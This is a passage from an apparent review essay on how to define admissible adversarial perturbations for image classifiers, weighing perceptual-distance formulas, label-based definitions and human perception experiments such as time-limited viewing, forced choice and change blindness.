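| Brightness | 0.47 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Fog | 0.61 | 1.87 | 0.49 |
| Snow | 0.82 | 2.53 | 0.53 |

Both measures admit the blur and the compression and exclude the replacement. PD also admits the noise, but DreamSim excludes it. PD's result is correct if only the label matters, but DreamSim's correctly reflects that heavy noise is a visible difference.

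PD wrongly excludes the brightened picture, along with fog, snow, frost and altered contrast, although they all preserve the label by the paper's own definition. The formula excludes the brightened picture because brightening a photograph moves it towards every stored photograph that is brighter overall. If every pixel value rises by 0.4, and some stored photograph is 0.3 brighter on average than the original and has a root-mean-square difference of 0.4 from it, PD is at least 2 × 0.4 × 0.3 / 0.4² = 1.5.

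The test of harmful changes was also easy, because each change replaced the whole photograph. Small edits that change the label, like the pineapple, are harder to catch and matter more for adversarial images. The study involved no human participants. The researchers say PD is not meant to rank two harmless changes by how similar they look and cannot replace a perceptual distance.

They also attacked robust ImageNet classifiers within an L∞ bound of 16/255 and then pulled the images back to a PD of at most 16/255. Accuracy rose from 25% to 32% for one network and from 4% to 17% for another. They took this as a sign that PD had removed unsafe changes. That seems doubtful, since a PD of 16/255 lets a picture move only about 3% of the way towards a stored one, which is far too little to change its label. With the limit at 1, PD would have excluded nothing within that L∞ bound unless a stored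 photograph differed from the original by less than 32/255 per value on average. Pulling the images back may also have raised accuracy by weakening the attack.

### Whose labels, and for which task?

Any set defined by labels depends on the list of labels. ImageNet distinguishes English foxhounds from Irish wolfhounds, so a change that turns one into the other is inadmissible, but the same change is admissible for a classifier that only has to recognise dogs. PD reflects this, because merging the two classes removes the unsafe directions between them. A variant of PD keeps the classes separate and gives less weight to changes towards distant classes, such as from a foxhound to a fire engine.

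The task also determines which parts of the picture matter. In one example, a change to the background had a PD of 1.4, above the limit, while a change to the object had a PD of 0.68. When the researchers supplied an outline of the object and ignored everything outside it, the background change scored 0 and the object change scored 1.78. This works if the background is irrelevant, but it might not be if the task were to recognise the place.

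Some images have no single correct label. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which an L∞ change of 16/255 made a cat look like a printed shower curtain, and both are ImageNet classes. Most of the invalid pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues found showed no clear object. Researchers can settle such cases by vote, but the voting rule then affects which images are in the set. If 65% of people read an altered "3" as a "5", the label has changed under a simple majority rule but not under the 70% rule used for MNIST.

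In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, sixty participants chose between two labels for generated pictures designed to make pairs of robust classifiers disagree. Two participants who saw the same picture agreed 81.3% of the time. The classifiers matched people's choices on the pictures designed to make them disagree only about half the time, no better than chance, even when all ten people who saw a picture had agreed. So people agreed often enough to expose the classifiers' errors, but defining the set by one correct label per picture would misdescribe many of these images.

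Ambiguity is also a problem at the edge of the set. A program can turn a "3" into a "5" through a series of changes, each too small to see. If every picture has exactly one correct label, the label must change at some step, so the set includes one picture and excludes another that looks identical.

Finally, a label-based set includes obviously doctored images, such as the one with the garish patch on the wall behind the bicycle. These images are acceptable under the content-preserving rules, but including them makes the set far too large when a guard or moderator would reject anything that looks doctored.

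### Pictures that only the classifier recognises

A change can also alter a picture so much that people would give it no label. Tramèr and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition, but *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* studies them. Its attack makes a change whose L2 norm exceeds a chosen threshold while keeping the classifier's original, correct answer. On CIFAR-10, the pictures become coloured noise. The classifier still gives them their original labels with almost complete confidence, and adversarial training did not help.

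The only human data so far come from a pilot in which five people made 260 judgements. Their accuracy fell from 88% at an L2 norm of 2.5 to 8% at 16, where they chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time. The figures at 16 are based on only 12 judgements, but the drop is too large to be due to chance. The pilot was too small to show whether the attack's changes affect people differently from random noise of the same size. For that question, and for ImageNet, the paper uses other networks as stand-ins for people.

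In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), people classified pictures that a network treats as equivalent. When that network was robust, people's performance correlated strongly with that of every robust network that classified the same pictures, but with that of only some standard networks. Robust training may therefore make a network's blind spots more like people's, although training against too large a bound adds new ones.

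## Is human perception stable enough to serve as the standard?

Definitions based on labels and those based on appearance both use people's answers as the final test, which assumes that people would give one answer about each picture. In experiments, the answer depends on how long people look, what they are asked and which replies they can choose from. Some perturbations computed from neural networks also change the answer a person gives about a picture.

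### Pictures shown for less than a tenth of a second

Elsayed and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, asked whether perturbations that fool many networks also mislead people. They used three pairs of familiar classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. To make each perturbation, they attacked ten networks at once and kept only pictures that all ten assigned to the wrong class of the pair. They set the L∞ size to 32/255, four times the usual bound, so that people could notice the perturbation on the screen but would still recognize the original class if they had time to look.

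The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions. Ten flashes of black and white noise followed to limit further processing of the picture. Participants then pressed one of two buttons. As a control, the researchers turned some perturbations upside down before adding them to the pictures. A flipped perturbation has the same size and nearly the same statistics as the original, but it hardly affected the networks.

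In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report that people's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the real perturbations than with the flipped ones (95% confidence interval). Not everyone showed this effect. Of the 35 people tested on cats and dogs, 22 were less accurate with the real perturbations, as were 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes and 23 of 32 for the vegetables.

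The perturbation might have caused the extra errors merely by degrading the image, so Elsayed and colleagues also ran trials in which neither button was correct. For example, they might show an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", this time at 40/255, and ask whether it was a cat or a dog. People chose the targeted class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, so the perturbation carried some information about that class. The bias was significant in quick answers but not in slow ones.

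The researchers counted these answers as errors because they differed from the label people give the unaltered picture. They argue that the alteration did not change the true class, because people with unlimited time generally still saw the original one. They were therefore judging what people see in a brief look by what people see in a longer one. This is reasonable, but it means a definition based on what people see must specify how long they look.

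The time limit may matter less than the paper's title suggests. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog test with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the real perturbations and 8.9% with the control. This 4.6-point gap is within the range from the brief test, but the comparison is rough because that range also covers the other two pairs. The team suggests that perturbations this large may simply hide parts of the picture that people need.

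### Which omelette looks more like a cat?

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested much smaller changes, of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps out of 255. Participants saw two altered versions of the same picture side by side for as long as they liked. In one of the three experiments, the picture showed one thing, such as an omelette, and an attack had pushed one version towards another class, such as "cat", and the other version towards a third class. Participants had to say which version looked more like a cat.

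Each experiment had nearly 400 participants. On average, they chose the version the networks favoured 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. The bias grew with the size of the change but was already present at 2/255, where people in the omelette experiment agreed with the networks on 52% of trials. A network that was not used to make the perturbations agreed on 85.3%.

Sharpness or general damage cannot easily explain this result, because people's choices between the same two pictures changed with the question they were asked. In some blocks of trials the researchers asked which picture looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like the second class.

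A bias of two points is too small to see in one person's answers. If the researchers divided the trials evenly among the four sizes, the 52% comes from about 9,300 answers and has a standard error of about half a point. With 100 answers, the standard error would be five points, which is too large to detect the bias. A set limited to changes with no measurable effect on people's answers would therefore shrink as experiments collected more answers.

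This bias is also very different from misidentifying the picture. Suppose a viewer would correctly name the omelette 9,999 times in 10,000, but one version looks slightly more cat-like than the other, by a ratio of 1.08 to 1. If the viewer's choices follow that ratio, they will pick the first version as more cat-like 52% of the time, yet still call both versions omelettes almost every time. The forced choice reveals the influence only because "omelette" is not an available answer. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single altered pictures, the participants made relatively few errors even at 16/255. A definition based on the majority's label would therefore still allow these pictures to count as adversarial examples.

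### Changes that replace what people see

People do report a different object when the changes are larger and come from an adversarially trained network. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed 119 people pictures for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine categories, including dog, bird, crab and insect. The perturbations had an L2 norm of up to 30 on pictures of 224 × 224 pixels. At that size, perturbations from an ordinary network had almost no effect, but with those from a network adversarially trained against L2 changes of up to 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category.

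That 90% is less informative than it looks, because someone who could make out nothing and guessed among nine buttons would miss the original category 89% of the time. Perturbations aimed at a particular category provide stronger evidence, since people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with a chance rate of 11%. Blending in part of a real picture from that category, at the same L2 norm, had no such effect.

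Gaziv and colleagues call these changes "low-norm" because people can still recognise images with random noise of the same size, but the changes are visible. An L2 norm of 30 is a root-mean-square change of about 20 steps out of 255 across all colour values. Typical ImageNet pictures are about 130 apart, so a change of 30 is almost a quarter of the usual distance between two unrelated pictures.

The researchers interpret the results as bugs in human vision, but the perturbations may instead have added enough of a dog or a crab to make the new answer correct. Two findings support this second interpretation. The disruption was much the same for exposures between 100 and 800 milliseconds, whereas an illusion caused by haste should fade with longer exposure. And when the researchers started from pure noise, which contained no animal to misidentify, people still chose the intended animal 70% of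 the time, though some of those pictures were unconvincing and people had to choose one of the nine animals. Even 800 milliseconds is short, so asking people to label the pictures with no time limit would be a better test. If most of them still named the new animal, the original experiment would be evidence against the L2 bound rather than against human perception as a standard.

### The answers people may give

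Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, used forced-choice experiments to argue that people understand many of the pictures that fool networks. Most of these pictures were patterns that look like no familiar object but that a network labels confidently, rather than faintly altered photographs. In one experiment, people chose from 48 labels, and about nine in ten participants agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

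Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed those data and found that people chose the network's label on only about 10% of trials, where guessing would give 2%. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first counts a person as agreeing after two matches in 48 trials. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that blindfolded participants would reach 45% by that measure.

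They then gave people ten of the patterns with four possible labels each. When the three wrong labels came at random from the original list, people picked the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels shared an obvious feature with the pattern, the rate fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. For a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano, the wrong labels then included "table lamp" and "cigarette lighter". The patterns were the same, so the difference came from the choice of wrong labels. That choice should matter less for faintly altered photographs, because the object is usually still obvious.

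### Detection depends on the task

Recent surveys give very different detection rates for the same L∞ bound. The first row of this table repeats results from Laidlaw et al.

| Task | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Two pictures in turn, one second each: same or different? | 11% | 39% |
| One bird photograph at a time: altered or not? | more than half | more than 80% |
| Two face photographs side by side: which is altered, or are they the same? | 35% | 60.8% |

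The tasks used different photographs and attacks, so the table does not isolate the effect of the question. It does show that detection rates at 8/255 vary across tasks.

The side-by-side figures come from the user study in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization*, in which 26 people judged 30 pairs at each strength. The paper treats the 35% as chance, since there were three possible answers, and concludes that the changes were indistinguishable in practice. But every pair contained an altered picture, so anyone who saw no difference and answered "the same" was marked wrong. If everyone who saw no difference answered this way, people saw the change in 35% of the pairs. With only two answers to choose from, they would have guessed on the remaining pairs and scored about 67% overall.

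Yes-or-no questions have a different problem, because some people answer "altered" more readily than others. Suppose that every picture gives an impression of noisiness that varies from one viewing to the next, and that altering it raises the average impression by one standard deviation. A viewer says "altered" whenever the impression passes some limit. These are the results for three limits:

| Viewer's limit | Altered pictures called altered | Unaltered pictures called altered |
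|---|---|---|
| High | 31% | 7% |
| Middling | 69% | 31% |
| Low | 84% | 50% |

All three viewers see equally well. A detection rate therefore means little without the rate of false alarms, and instructions can change both.

In the bird survey, Redgrave and Czajka first showed participants two pairs of photographs. Each pair had an unaltered photograph beside an altered one, with the alteration at 8/255 in the first pair and 1/255 in the second. Four-fifths of the pictures that followed were altered. People who had no examples and expected few altered pictures would probably notice less, but the survey did not compare prepared and unprepared viewers on the same pictures.

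Whether people notice a change can depend more on attention than on the size of the change. *To See or Not to See* (Rensink, O'Regan and Clark, 1997) describes experiments that alternated a photograph with a version in which an object had vanished, moved or changed colour. When a blank screen of 80 milliseconds separated the two, people took about 11 seconds on average to find changes to the less interesting parts of a scene. Without the blank, they took about one second. This failure to notice large changes is called change blindness.

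A test that puts a blank between two pictures can therefore class an obvious change as invisible because nobody looked in the right place. The risk is greatest for local changes, such as a patch on a wall. This risk is lower for noise spread over the whole picture, because it is present wherever a viewer looks.

### From a detection curve to a set

As a change grows stronger, the share of viewers who notice it usually rises gradually. An admissible set needs a yes or a no for each picture, so someone must choose a cut-off τ:

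x′ is admissible if P(notice x′ | original x, observer, viewing conditions) ≤ τ.

Suppose detection rises along a normal curve, with half of viewers noticing a change of 4 steps and a standard deviation of 2 steps. If a change is allowed when at most 50% of viewers notice it, the limit is 4 steps. At 25% the limit falls to 2.7 steps, and at 10% to 1.4. Nothing about human vision favours one of these cut-offs over the others. The curve also differs between kinds of change, since Sen and his co-authors measured different thresholds along different directions.

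Whether a change counts as noticeable depends on whether the observer is one person, an average or a crowd. An average detection rate of 50% could mean that everyone notices the change half the time, or that half of people always notice it and the rest never do. The difference matters to an attacker who must get past one particular person. If each viewer independently has a 25% chance of noticing a change, the chance that at least one of 20 notices it is 99.7%, so a picture that usually gets past one moderator may still be noticed once it is published.

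Whether a person can see a perturbation also depends on the screen, the lighting and the viewing distance. In the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, a picture 224 pixels wide filled about six degrees of the field of view, or 37 pixels per degree. A person with normal sight can resolve roughly 60 pixels per degree. From twice the distance there would be 75, and noise that alternates from one pixel to the next would blur into grey. Zooming in would make it visible again. Veerabadran and colleagues tested people online and could not control these conditions. They instead designed perturbations that still worked after the picture was rotated by up to 30 degrees, moved or shrunk to half its size.

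### Does similarity behave like a distance?

Judged similarity may not follow the rules for a distance, which is a further problem for the true perceptual distance d*. A distance is zero between a thing and itself, is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality. In *Features of Similarity*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1977) collected evidence that judged similarity breaks all three rules.

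Of 69 people, 66 preferred the statement "North Korea is similar to China" to "China is similar to North Korea". Other groups rated such pairs as more similar when the less prominent country came first. Tversky argued against the triangle inequality by pointing out that Jamaica resembles Cuba in geography and Cuba resembled Soviet Russia in politics, but Jamaica and Russia had little in common. People also sometimes fail to recognise identical things as identical, and how often they fail depends on the thing.

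Tversky proposed that people compare features instead of measuring a distance. The similarity of a to b is

s(a, b) = θ · f(shared) − α · f(only in a) − β · f(only in b),

where f measures how prominent a group of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. Similarity then differs between the two directions by

s(a, b) − s(b, a) = (α − β) · [f(only in b) − f(only in a)].

For a photograph and its faintly altered copy, both terms in the square brackets are close to zero, so the asymmetry should almost vanish. An admissible set also always starts from a given original, so the researcher needs the comparison in only one direction. The Jamaica example matters little here too, because it depends on people switching from geography to politics, and two nearly identical pictures have few differences to switch between. The evidence about countries is therefore a weak objection to using d* for faint changes,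 though a stronger one to using it for recoloured walls or different bicycles.

A more serious problem is that people in same-or-different tests sometimes call two copies of one picture different. If they do so more often for gravel than for clear sky, the distance calculated from their raw answers will be larger between two copies of a gravel picture than between two copies of a sky picture. Experimenters can correct for this by including identical pairs of every picture, but this requires many more trials.

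Tversky also found that people's judgments of similarity depend on the other options. When asked which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most like Austria, 49% of people chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. The other pictures in a set can similarly affect how people judge a picture. SCOOTER's participants rated unaltered photographs as less genuine when the changes to the altered ones were subtle. A distance between two pictures cannot reproduce this effect, because it depends only on those two pictures.

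### Fixing the observer and the screen

A researcher can remove most of this variation by specifying the test in full, as Zhang, Li and colleagues did for their attacks on image-quality models. Besides the one-second exposures and the 75% cut-off, they fixed the half-second of grey between pictures, the viewing distance (twice the screen's height), the resolution and brightness of the 24-inch monitor, and the office lighting (about 200 lux). Under such rules, whether a picture belongs to the set is a factual question that another laboratory could check, within sampling error.

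Colour science has long worked this way. In 1931 the CIE defined a standard observer from the colour matches of 17 people looking at a small patch, and in 1964 it added another for larger patches. No actual person's colour matches fit either standard exactly, yet manufacturers around the world rely on them. However, the comparison makes a similar standard for adversarial images look somewhat more workable than it is, because finding faint noise in a photograph depends far more on knowing what to look for than matching two patches does.

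A fixed test makes the set well defined but less general. A classifier that resisted every picture in Zhang, Li and colleagues' set would be safe against changes that most people miss in one second on that monitor. It might still fail on a change that people would notice in the laboratory but miss on a phone in sunlight.

Choosing the most demanding observer, a trained examiner with the original and altered files open and unlimited time, avoids admitting changes that ordinary viewers would see. But it also excludes many changes that a hurried moderator would miss. An attacker could still use those changes against the moderator, and they would be admissible if the moderator were the standard.
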